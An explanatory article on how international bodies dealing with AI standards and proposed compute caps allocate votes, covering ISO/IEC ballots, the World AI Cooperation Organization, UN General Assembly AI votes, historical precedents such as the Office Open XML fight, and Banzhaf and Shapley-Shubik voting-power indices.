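# Weighted and stratified voting in international bodies on AI standards and compute rules

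## What AI bodies decide and how votes can be distributed

Like other international organisations, most international bodies that deal with artificial intelligence (AI) either give each member state one vote or have members negotiate until none of them objects. Weighted voting gives members different numbers of votes, according to some measure such as population or money paid in. Stratified voting sorts members into groups and counts support group by group. Both methods are already in use. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank have weighted their members' votes since their founding in 1944, and the Council of the European Union takes many decisions by counting both countries and people.

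What AI bodies decide strongly affects whether they could do the same and whether their members would keep accepting it. Some bodies write technical standards, while others, which so far have only been proposed, would limit computing power.

### A standard and a compute rule

ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guide to managing the risks of AI, is a typical standard. It comes from Subcommittee 42 (SC 42) of a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members are national standards bodies, one per country, and under ISO's statutes each has one vote. Experts from these bodies write a draft, which normally goes through an enquiry ballot and then an approval ballot. According to a briefing by JSA, the Japanese Standards Association, a draft passes each ballot if at least two thirds of the voting P-members are in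 favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. P-members ("participating" members) are the national bodies committed to active work in the committee.

Under ISO's statutes, a standard that passes this test is a recommendation, which members may follow or ignore. Ignoring it can cause problems, since customers may require it in contracts, and ISO/IEC (2026) note in the foreword to their joint rulebook that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status. Still, a firm that thinks a risk-management standard is bad can manage its risks in some other way.

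A compute rule leaves no such room. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, and also the amount of calculation they perform, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. To make evasion harder, it would require any cluster with computing power above that of 16 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept in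 a monitored facility. By the estimates Scher and colleagues cite, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the limit, so the cap would forbid runs of a size that companies have already carried out. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

A national body that loses a vote in SC 42 can ignore the standard, but a state that loses a vote on a compute cap has to stop its own companies from using chips they have paid for, and let inspectors in to check. Few states would have to do this. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90 percent of the data centres that other organisations use for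 AI work, while more than 150 countries have none. If each state had one vote, those without data centres could impose a cap on those with them, with little direct effect on themselves. They would still have a stake in the decision, because the accidents and attacks that a cap aims to prevent would cross borders.

Governments have long chosen voting rules according to how much a vote can affect them. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) reports that the technical unions of the nineteenth century moved from unanimity to majority voting partly because their authority was narrow enough for states to give up a veto. It also finds the strictest thresholds where money, security or the founding treaty is at stake. The overview describes itself as a rough research note and takes much of its information from conversations with language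 models, so its details need some care. But the pattern fits well-known cases such as NATO, which acts only when no member objects, and the IMF, which needs 85 percent of the votes to amend its founding articles.

Standards and compute rules can overlap. A cap on training compute needs an agreed method for counting FLOP, which a standards committee might well write. That voluntary standard would then help determine who falls under a binding limit.

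### One proposal under each voting rule

A voting rule sets how many votes each member holds and the decision threshold, which is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. People easily confuse the two. Suppose five states belong to a body that must decide whether to ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP.

| Member | Share of compute | Share of population | Position on the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
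| A | 40% | 10% | Against |
| B | 35% | 40% | For |
| C | 15% | 5% | Against |
| D | 6% | 30% | For |
| E | 4% | 15% | For |

*Unanimity* requires every member to vote in favour, so the ban fails. *Consensus* means adoption without a vote when no member formally objects. The ban still fails if A or C objects, but it passes if both stay silent to avoid a public dispute. A consensus decision is therefore weak evidence that everyone agreed.

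*One state, one vote* gives each member one vote, whatever its size, wealth or stake. With a *simple majority*, meaning more than half the votes, the ban passes by three to two. A *supermajority* is any higher threshold short of unanimity. At two thirds, the ban fails because three out of five is only 60 percent, and any two members can form a *blocking minority*, a group large enough to keep a proposal from reaching the threshold. Abstentions can change the result. Many rules count only the members "present and voting", so if C abstained instead of opposing, the ban would pass with three votes out of four.

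Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love (2024) observe in *Voting rights in treaties* that treaties usually give each member state one vote, and the main exception they name is for regional blocs. A recent example is in the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, reproduced in the European Union's *Art. 25 Right to vote* (2025). A bloc may vote on behalf of its member states, casting one vote for each that has joined the treaty, so no state counts more than once.

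Under *weighted voting*, the outcome can depend on what the weights are based on. B, D and E, who support the ban, hold 45 of 100 votes when votes are proportional to compute, so the ban fails. It passes when votes are proportional to population, because the same three members then hold 85. No member changes sides, which is why disputes over weighted voting so often turn into disputes over whether to use compute, population or some other measure.

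A *double majority* rule requires a proposal to pass two counts. For many of its decisions, the Council of the European Union needs the support of at least 55 percent of member states, representing at least 65 percent of the Union's population. B, D and E together make up 60 percent of the members and have 85 percent of the people, so the ban would pass under those thresholds. It would fail if the second count used compute instead of population.

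*Stratified voting* sorts members into categories and either counts support in each category or fixes each category's share of the votes. Often each category forms a *chamber*, a group that must separately approve a decision, or at least not oppose it. If A and B, the large holders of compute, form one chamber and C, D and E form the other, the second chamber supports the ban by two to one and the first splits evenly. The ban fails if every chamber must approve it by a majority but passes if it is enough that no chamber has a majority against it, a difference in wording that negotiators could easily treat as a detail.

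ISO already does something like this when several committees develop a standard together. Only the P-members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds test, as JSA explains, even though no national body formally has more votes than another.

### Vetoes, permanent seats and informal influence

Members with equal votes can still have unequal power if some hold a veto, which lets a single member block a decision. Each of the 15 members of the UN Security Council has one vote, and nine votes carry a decision, but any of the five permanent members can block it on matters of substance. Weighted votes can also give a member a veto, but only if the threshold for a decision is high enough. At the IMF, amendments need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States, the only country with more than 15 percent, can block them by itself. Its share is too small to block decisions that need 70 percent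 alone.

A permanent seat on a council does not guarantee the power to block its decisions. *Article III*, part of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an agency with a 15-state executive council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would hold permanent seats, ten other states would be elected, and each state would have one vote. The agency's director-general could change the FLOP threshold immediately where delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. If the council reached no consensus after 24 hours of talks, a simple majority of those present and voting would decide, with a quorum of two thirds, or ten members. Under this draft, the ten elected states could meet without the United States or China, and six of them could keep a lower threshold in force.

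Neither the United States nor China seems likely to sign that. Scher and colleagues, who share the book's view of the danger, propose an executive council that starts with those two countries alone and admits others as necessary. Their design favours the two without weighted votes, because at first no other country is a member.

Vote counts do not measure informal influence. A national body that pays for a committee's secretariat and sends most of its experts can shape the text long before the ballot. Camelli and de Mooij warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms as well as governments, since technical advantages turn into political ones. Funding can also bring influence. Only states can join the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, but it may accept contributions from corporations if its council approves (Magliveras, 2026). Formal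 votes still matter, even where they are rare. The IMF's executive board seldom takes one, but its directors negotiate knowing roughly what the count would be.

### Who decides on AI today

The organisations that now adopt standards, resolutions or programmes on AI differ in membership at least as much as in how they vote. The newest is the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), and Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records at least five more signatures on 31 July. The oldest arrangements are changing too. According to Rossi's *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (2026), one common rulebook would replace the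 separate supplements of ISO, IEC and their joint committee on 5 October 2026.

| Body | What it adopts | Who votes, and by what rule |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Voluntary international AI standards | National standards bodies, one vote each; two thirds of voting P-members for, at most a quarter of all votes against |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European AI standards | National standards bodies, with weighted votes on formal adoption |
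| ITU | Technical recommendations | Member states, one vote each; usually consensus |
| UN General Assembly | Non-binding resolutions on AI | Member states, one vote each; simple majority, or two thirds on important questions |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Cooperation programmes, common positions on rules and standards | Member states; consensus, failing which two thirds of members present and voting |
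| Industry foundation | Open-source software and technical protocols | Companies; seats on the board often depend on the membership fee |

No international body currently votes on a compute cap, so the draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It has to create an agency to do so. The functions that Magliveras lists for the World AI Cooperation Organization include matching supply with demand, building capacity and aligning technical standards, but not licensing or limiting training runs. The General Assembly's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026, is a forum for exchange that does not negotiate treaties. The European Union comes closest with its AI Act of 2024, which puts extra duties, such as testing and reporting, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer that meets these duties may still train a model of any size.

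### Legitimacy and stability

A body has legitimacy in the normative sense if it has the right to make a rule, which it may lack even when it has the votes to pass one. Only argument can establish that right. For example, one would have to show why the owners of chips should obey a majority of states that own none. A body has legitimacy in the sociological sense if those affected believe it has the right. Researchers can measure this belief by asking people about it or by observing whether they defer to decisions they dislike.

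Camelli and de Mooij argue that the UN's advantage is its universal membership, because rules made by a smaller group would reflect the power of the few who build AI. Their argument is mainly about legitimacy in the normative sense, meaning whether a body has a right to rule. A survey of people who work at international organisations, which Forethought summarises, concerns legitimacy in the sociological sense, meaning whether people see a body as legitimate. Respondents perceived more legitimacy where membership was regional rather than global, where non-state actors had access, and where diplomats deliberated. The finding about regional membership is in tension with the case for universal membership but does not refute it, because insiders' opinions cannot settle whether a body has a right to rule, and insiders are not the people whom most rules affect.

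Stability covers whether members join, stay and comply, and whether they can manage *re-weighting*, which means changing their vote shares after the founding as their positions change. The IMF is fairly stable, but its legitimacy is contested. It has used weighted votes for about eighty years, while developing countries complain that the weights underrepresent them and that its loan conditions are too restrictive as a result. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor, has roughly the opposite problem. It gives states with different interests their own chambers, and developing countries a substantial voice, but the United States has never joined. Forethought tentatively attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, though a treaty that needs approval from two thirds of the US Senate can fail for many reasons.

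The IMF's members also have a reason to stay that has little to do with votes, since it lends to them when others will not. Forethought itself says states might accept weighted voting only in lending institutions, or only where members pay in substantial sums. A body that capped compute would have no loans to offer. Scher and colleagues suggest offering states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing economic sanctions where these are not enough. Sanctions might well bring reluctant states in, but would give them no reason to think the votes fair.

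## One state, one vote: its justification and its record

Governments that defend one state, one vote usually appeal to sovereign equality, the principle that all states have the same legal standing. Article 2(1) of the UN Charter makes this principle the basis of the United Nations, and Article 18 gives every member one vote in the General Assembly. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel had already defended the idea in 1758 by comparing states to people, writing that a dwarf is as much a man as a giant, and a small republic as much a sovereign state as the most powerful kingdom.

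Vattel's comparison does not yet show that a body on AI should count votes equally. The full argument runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: All states are equal in law.

Premise 2: No international rule binds a state without its consent.

Premise 3: Weak states have few ways of protecting themselves against strong ones except their votes.

Conclusion: International bodies should give each member state one vote.

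Premise 1 is sound law, but it supports less than its defenders often suppose. The jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1944 that legal equality means an equal capacity to hold rights and duties, which is compatible with holding different ones. Two shareholders are equal before the law even if one owns more shares and so casts more votes. The Charter combines sovereign equality with a veto for five members of the Security Council, and joining the IMF with a small voting share doesn't make a country less sovereign. Premise 1 rules out forcing a state into a body that gives its vote less weight, but not setting up such a body for states that join freely.

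Premise 2 describes how treaties work, since a treaty creates duties only for the states that accept it. Majority voting fits this principle poorly, because a state that loses a vote has not agreed to the decision. The usual reply is that the state agreed to the procedure when it joined. This is reasonable, but it applies just as well to weighted voting, because a state that accepts 2 percent of the votes has consented to its share as fully as one that accepts one vote in fifty. Consent therefore supports equal votes only indirectly. When founders cannot agree on a measure for weighting votes, equal shares are the obvious fallback, since some founder will reject the justification for any other division. Consent also counts for less when staying out would harm a state, as it would under the threat of sanctions.

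The argument then depends mostly on Premise 3. A state with no chips and no AI companies has nothing to withhold in a negotiation about AI, but it can trade its vote for something it wants. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 percent on average while it held one of the elected seats on the Security Council, so votes are evidently valuable. The same finding also counts against Premise 3, because it suggests that strong states can buy the votes that are supposed to restrain them. A government with a vote to sell is still better off than one without, but whether its people are better off depends on what it does with the money, which equal voting does not affect.

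### Unequal populations and powerless majorities

India has more than 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu about 10,000, yet each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. The two thirds of UN members with the smallest populations together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so in principle they could pass a resolution even if governments representing the other nine tenths opposed it. Critics conclude that equal voting among states gives people in small states far more voting power than people in large ones.

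One reply to the objection that equal votes ignore population is that international bodies address governments, and each government has to carry out their decisions within its own territory, whatever its population. Another is that population weights would often count people on behalf of governments they did not elect. Votes proportional to population would give the Chinese government a weight of 1.4 billion, although Chinese citizens cannot vote it out. This is a good reason to distrust population weights but a weak argument for equal votes, because an unelected government gets a vote under both rules. The objection is then only a reason to be careful with language, since a majority of states may well not be a majority of humanity, and diplomats who have just won a vote tend to blur the difference.

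The other standard objection is that a majority may vote for something that only the minority can carry out. This hardly matters for a technical standard, which companies in any country can adopt, but a compute rule depends on the few countries with large data centres. If every state without such centres voted for a cap on training runs and the United States voted against it, the largest runs would go ahead.

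Defenders of equal voting can answer that majorities influence behaviour without force. A resolution gives campaigners and opposition parties a text to cite and makes dissent more embarrassing for a government. States without data centres may also control things AI companies need, such as minerals, electricity, building sites and customers. And if votes were weighted by stakes instead, the companies' home governments would largely decide how far to limit their own companies, which many people would find worse. Recent votes on AI provide some evidence of how much a majority can influence a powerful dissenter.

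### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China chose equal votes for the organisation it founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Each member has one vote in the Council, which makes the organisation's decisions, according to a Kommersant commentary by Anna Sytnik, a member of an expert council on the BRICS group of emerging economies (Sytnik, in *Интеллектуальное большинство*). According to Magliveras, Article 7 allows a vote only after members have made every effort to reach consensus and failed. At least two thirds of all members must then attend, and two thirds of those present and voting must approve the decision.

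These two fractions multiply, so a decision can pass with the support of less than half the membership. With the 29 original signatories as members, 20 must be present, because two thirds of 29 is 19.3. If all 20 vote, 14 must be in favour, because two thirds of 20 is 13.3. Magliveras gives the figure as 13, apparently by rounding down, but 13 out of 20 is only 65 percent. Thirteen votes would be enough if one of the 20 abstained, because only 19 votes would then count.

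| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends and nobody abstains | Votes needed if all attend and nobody abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The first row matters because the agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that in a three-member organisation a single member could carry a decision. This could happen only if just two members attended and one of them abstained, since if both voted they would have to agree. He is right to worry more broadly that an organisation with a worldwide mandate could begin its work as an arrangement between two or three governments, and that later members would inherit the rules of procedure those few had adopted.

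Signatures have come faster than ratifications. Fudan University records eight more signatures at the end of July, by Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That made 37 signatories, all listed by name in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies. Sytnik reports that by 12 August China's foreign minister was speaking of 38 founding states, none of them in the G7 or the EU. On 6 November, the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress decided to ratify the agreement, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first of the 38 to do so, as EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also noted, so at that point the agreement needed two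 more ratifications. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote a foreign ministry spokesman as saying on 9 November that China hoped more countries would join.

China accepted one vote in 38, although it would hold roughly two fifths of the votes if they followed population. A government that drafts the papers, hosts the staff and pays for projects can do without extra votes. Sytnik argues that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. The headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the treaty's depositary, which keeps the official text and receives ratifications. The treaty requires regional balance in the secretariat and in the choice of chairperson, but no fixed rotation between regions. It provides for no permanent independent body of technical experts, although one of the organisation's aims is to align technical standards.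 It also does not limit how much of the budget a single donor may supply.

Members' regular contributions will differ too, though each member has one vote, as in the UN. Magliveras describes a scale based on the classes of the Universal Postal Union, which may also take account of a country's level of development and ability to pay. A member that dislikes a decision can withdraw with at least a year's notice.

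The number of signatures is weak evidence that equal voting attracts members, because China also offers them other benefits. Sytnik lists 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 states. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a Slovak institute's collection of expert views, Veronika Blablová suggests that access to AI capabilities is the main attraction, and that it may be a mistake to see the organisation chiefly as a norm-setting body. India has stayed out despite the equal votes, though Sytnik thinks it might join if members turned out to have real influence over decisions.

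### AI at the General Assembly

The General Assembly has made decisions about the same two AI bodies three times since August 2025, with less agreement each time. The bodies are a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the AI panel and the Dialogue without a vote. Speaking for the EU, Denmark's representative welcomed the consensus as proof of the UN's continuing relevance, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports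 that the American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

The United States objected to more than the UN's mandate. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* quotes the US representative as saying that her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained that the panel's selection had not been transparent. UN Secretary-General António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, who had links to a Russian state bank.

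The third decision split the membership. Russia's mission to the UN, cited in 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), said that the Second Committee approved a Russian draft resolution on support for the panel and the Dialogue on 24 November 2026. The committee handles economic and financial matters, and every UN member has a seat. The vote was 79 to 57. Russian outlets report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites a UN press release, reports 47. EconoTimes gives the same number of abstentions for a trade resolution in that report, so it may have used one resolution's figure for both. The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December.

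| Decision | For | Against | Share of votes cast in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | No vote | No vote | Adopted by consensus |
| Appointing the panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 98% |
| Russian draft on both bodies, November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 58% |

The Russian draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, called for wider access for developing countries, and left out military uses, according to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the result as a victory for countries that want to build a digital future without taking orders from a handful of states and corporations. But Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The EU complained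 that the text tried to steer a separate UN process on digital policy before talks there had properly begun, and the United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. The 57 votes against the draft should therefore not all be counted as opposition to the panel, which many of those governments had voted to appoint.

The states in favour were a mixed group as well. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China among them, so the vote did not simply divide countries with AI industries from those without. Blablová suggests that China's new organisation could give the country a lasting group of supporters for its positions at the UN. The November vote offers little evidence of this so far. India and Egypt voted in favour though neither has joined the organisation. Zambia, one of its original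 signatories, abstained because developing countries had no secure funding to take part in the next Dialogue, and an equal vote is of little use to a government that cannot pay for a delegation.

The voting threshold matters as much here as the equality of the votes. A majority of 58 percent is enough in a General Assembly committee, where a simple majority of those present and voting decides. It would have failed under the two-thirds rule that the Assembly applies to important questions, or in the Council of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The votes in favor came from only 41 percent of the UN's 193 members.

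### What a majority can do without the United States

The vote of 117 to 2 achieved its purpose. The panel's members began their three-year terms the same day, and the Dialogue met in July 2026 as planned. Both needed only a mandate, a secretariat and a place to meet, all of which the UN could supply itself, so American opposition did not stop either one.

The panel is limited in what it can learn and in what will follow from its reports. Its task is to synthesise existing research, and a vote of the Assembly does not oblige American companies to give it access to unpublished work or unreleased models. Even governments that voted in favour did not rest the panel's authority on the size of the majority. Britain's representative said that independence, scientific rigour, integrity and a range of perspectives would give the panel legitimacy and make its reports widely used. The panel will have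 to demonstrate those qualities in its work, since a larger majority would not have supplied them.

Being outvoted does not appear to have changed the American position. At a Security Council meeting in September 2026 the United States firmly opposed global governance of AI while China called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). Seven months is a short time for a position to change, and the vote may still have made it easier for other governments to support the panel in public.

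A vote on nuclear weapons comes closer to the situation a compute rule would create. In 2025 the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The opponents included six of the nine nuclear-armed states: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A large majority was telling a few states how to manage weapons that only they possess, and it could not make them comply.

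The demand itself was less controversial than the vote suggests. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but a year later the United States voted against a resolution on much the same subject. Governments may accept a limit they have worked out with a rival and refuse a similar one from an assembly, perhaps because they didn't choose the wording or because they don't want to concede that the assembly may make demands on such matters. That is discouraging for anyone hoping to cap compute through equal votes. Large majorities may still help to put a subject on the agenda of the states that matter most, though in this case the agreement came before the resolution.

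### Office Open XML

Bodies that give each member an equal vote have adopted decisions despite strong opposition, and three of these cases are old enough to show what happened afterwards. One arose in ISO and IEC, under nearly the same voting rule that now applies to AI standards.

A standard needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, which gives most of the say to national bodies that have committed themselves to the work. It also fails if more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative, so the wider membership can stop a standard that many countries dislike. Neither count includes abstentions or negative votes without technical reasons. Every national body has an equal vote in each count, whether it represents the United States or Malta.

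Microsoft wanted international recognition for Office Open XML, the file format behind its Word, Excel and PowerPoint documents. Governments had begun to ask for open formats, and a rival called OpenDocument was already an ISO/IEC standard. The industry association Ecma submitted Microsoft's format for fast-track approval, which skips most of the usual committee stages before the ballot. In the weeks before the ballot closed in September 2007, about eleven national bodies upgraded to participating member (P-member) status, and most of them voted in favour.

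Similar recruitment went on inside some countries. In Sweden, more than twenty companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the national committee shortly before it met. A Microsoft employee had written to partners offering marketing support if they joined and voted yes. Microsoft later described the offer as a mistake. The Swedish standards institute annulled the committee's decision because one company had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained.

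| Ballot | P-members in favour (at least 66.7% needed) | All votes against (at most 25% allowed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | Failed |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | Passed |

The proposal failed both parts of the test in September, despite the newcomers' votes. It passed in March, after delegates had spent a week in Geneva working through hundreds of comments and several established members, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, had changed their votes from no to yes. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, complaining among other things that the meeting had been too short to discuss most of the comments properly. The boards of ISO and IEC rejected the appeals, and the standard came out in November 2008.

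The late recruits did further harm afterwards. Many new P-members of the subcommittee responsible for document formats took little interest in its other work, and several of its next ballots failed because fewer than half of its members voted. Equal votes make this kind of recruitment attractive, since a company gains as much voting support from a country with no software industry as from one of the world's largest software producers. The same tactic could be used in AI standards, where a handful of companies have the motive and the money for it. Requiring P-members to take part for about a year before their votes counted would prevent much of this recruitment while keeping votes equal.

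The standard was voluntary. Microsoft's software did not save files in the standard's strict version until Office 2013. In 2014 the British government chose OpenDocument for sharing editable documents, although Britain's standards body had voted for Microsoft's format.

### Ractopamine in meat

A narrow majority may pass a standard but fail to make opponents follow it. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of the UN's food and health agencies, had argued for several years over ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States and other meat exporters wanted a maximum level for residues in meat, which would have implied that meat below the level was safe. The European Union, China and Russia did not allow the drug. In July 2012 the Commission gave up on consensus and adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. If one supporter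 had voted against the limits, the vote would have been tied and they would have failed.

Codex standards are voluntary, but they have legal weight in trade. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety, a country's rules are presumed lawful if they conform to a Codex standard, while a country with stricter rules may have to justify them scientifically. This explains why governments fought so hard over a recommendation. Voluntary AI standards could also become controversial, since international standards have a similar status under the agreement on technical barriers to trade.

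The EU and China, which had lost the vote, kept their bans on ractopamine, and within months Russia was restricting imports of American meat over the drug. In 2019 the American operations of large meat companies such as JBS and Tyson moved to stop their suppliers using it, largely so that they could sell pork to China. Although the exporters had won the vote, some of them ended up following the rules of importers who had lost it.

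It is hard to blame equal voting alone for this. Weighting votes by meat consumption or trade might have changed the result, but a two-vote margin would have been a poor basis for a disputed standard under any weighting. A higher threshold would have left the Commission without a standard, and some members would have preferred that to one that nearly half of the voting members opposed.

### The 2012 telecommunications treaty

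The closest parallel to negotiating a treaty on compute was the ITU's conference in Dubai that December. Members met to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty on how countries connect their networks and settle charges. The ITU's secretary-general had promised that the conference would work by consensus. Several governments, including Russia and China, wanted the treaty to cover security and spam, and some proposals extended it to the internet itself. The United States and many European countries feared such clauses would lend support to censorship.

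The consensus broke down on the last full day of negotiations. Iran called for a vote on a line in the preamble about states' right of access to telecommunications services, and won 77 to 33. The American delegation announced that it could not sign the treaty, and Britain, Canada and others took the same position. When the conference closed, 89 states signed and 55 eligible states did not, some because they wanted to consult their governments first.

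The majority adopted its text, but the text could bind only the states that accepted it. It took effect among those states in 2015, while the others remained under the 1988 regulations, so the ITU had two versions of what was meant to be a single worldwide treaty. This did little damage in practice because telephone and internet companies mostly connect their networks under commercial contracts, and traffic between the two groups of countries continued.

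A split over a compute cap would be harder to tolerate. Signatories would have to restrain their own companies while companies in other states trained larger models, so each signatory with an AI industry would have a reason to leave. Winning the vote could therefore make the agreement less likely to last if the majority settled for a text that the United States or China would not sign.

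## Why a member's share of votes differs from its power

Weighting votes by compute looks like a way to stop states without data centres from outvoting the states that have them, while still giving everyone a say. In practice it can leave most members with no say at all. Suppose a body that regulates compute has four members, and each casts as many votes as its percentage of their combined compute: 75 for A, 15 for B, and 5 each for C and D. If a decision needs more than half the votes, A can pass or block anything alone. B, C and D hold a quarter of the votes between them but have no voting power, because their votes never change a result. (The IMF uses "voting power" to mean a member's share of the votes, which hides this difference.)

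From 1958 to 1972, a treaty gave Luxembourg one of the 17 votes in the Council of the European Economic Community, but that vote could never change a decision on a European Commission proposal. These decisions needed 12 votes. The other five members had either four votes or two each, so their combined votes always came to an even number. Luxembourg's vote would have mattered only if the others had cast exactly 11, which was impossible. Petróczy (2026), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, calls this probably the most famous case of a member with votes and no influence.

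### Two ways to measure voting power

The American lawyer John Banzhaf published a measure of voting power in 1965, unaware that the British psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose had worked out an equivalent one in 1946. It starts from a list of every possible coalition, meaning every set of members that might vote in favour. Four members can form 16 coalitions, including the empty one. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the proposal would fail without its votes. The Banzhaf index of member i is

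βᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)

where sᵢ is the number of coalitions to which i is critical and n is the number of members. In words, it is the member's share of all the cases in which anyone is critical. Dividing sᵢ by 2ⁿ⁻¹ instead gives the absolute Banzhaf index, which is the probability that i's vote decides the outcome if all the other members vote by tossing a coin.

To give B, C and D some influence, the body might raise its threshold to 80 votes. It might also require three of the four members to agree, a rule called a double majority. Or it might drop the weights and give each member one vote, with three votes needed to pass a proposal. The table shows which members are critical to each coalition under these rules. It leaves out eight coalitions, which fail under all of them.

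| Coalition | Share of compute | 80 votes needed | 80 votes and three members needed | One vote each, three needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 90 | A, B | Fails | Fails |
| A, C | 80 | A, C | Fails | Fails |
| A, D | 80 | A, D | Fails | Fails |
| A, B, C | 95 | A | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 95 | A | A, B, D | A, B, D |
| A, C, D | 85 | A | A, C, D | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | 25 | Fails | Fails | B, C, D |
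| A, B, C, D | 100 | A | A | None |

With a threshold of 80, A is critical seven times and each of the others once, so the Banzhaf shares are 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent. B has three times as many votes as C or D but no more power, because A needs one partner and any of the three will do. If a proposal also needs the support of three members, A is critical four times and each of the others twice, and the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent. A keeps its veto but needs two partners. Without the vote threshold, A would lose its veto, because B, C and D could pass a proposal by themselves. A simple majority threshold would give the same result as 80 here, since A has at least 85 votes with any two partners and the other three have only 25 together. With one vote each, all four members have 25 percent of the power, and B, C and D can bind A although they hold only a quarter of the compute.

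The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik had proposed another index in 1954. Imagine that the members come out in favour of a proposal one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes first bring the total up to the threshold, and a member's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which it is pivotal. As a formula,

φᵢ = Σ k!(n − k − 1)! / n!

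where the sum runs over every losing coalition that i's votes would turn into a winning one, and k is the number of members in that coalition before i joins.

Four members can line up in 24 orders. At a threshold of 80, A is pivotal in the 18 orders where it does not come first, or 75 percent. In the other six, the member right after A is pivotal, so B, C and D are each pivotal in two orders, or 8.3 percent.

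| Rule | Banzhaf shares of A, B, C and D (%) | Shapley-Shubik shares (%) | Winning coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 votes | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 8 of 16 |
| 80 votes | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 75, 8.3, 8.3, 8.3 | 7 of 16 |
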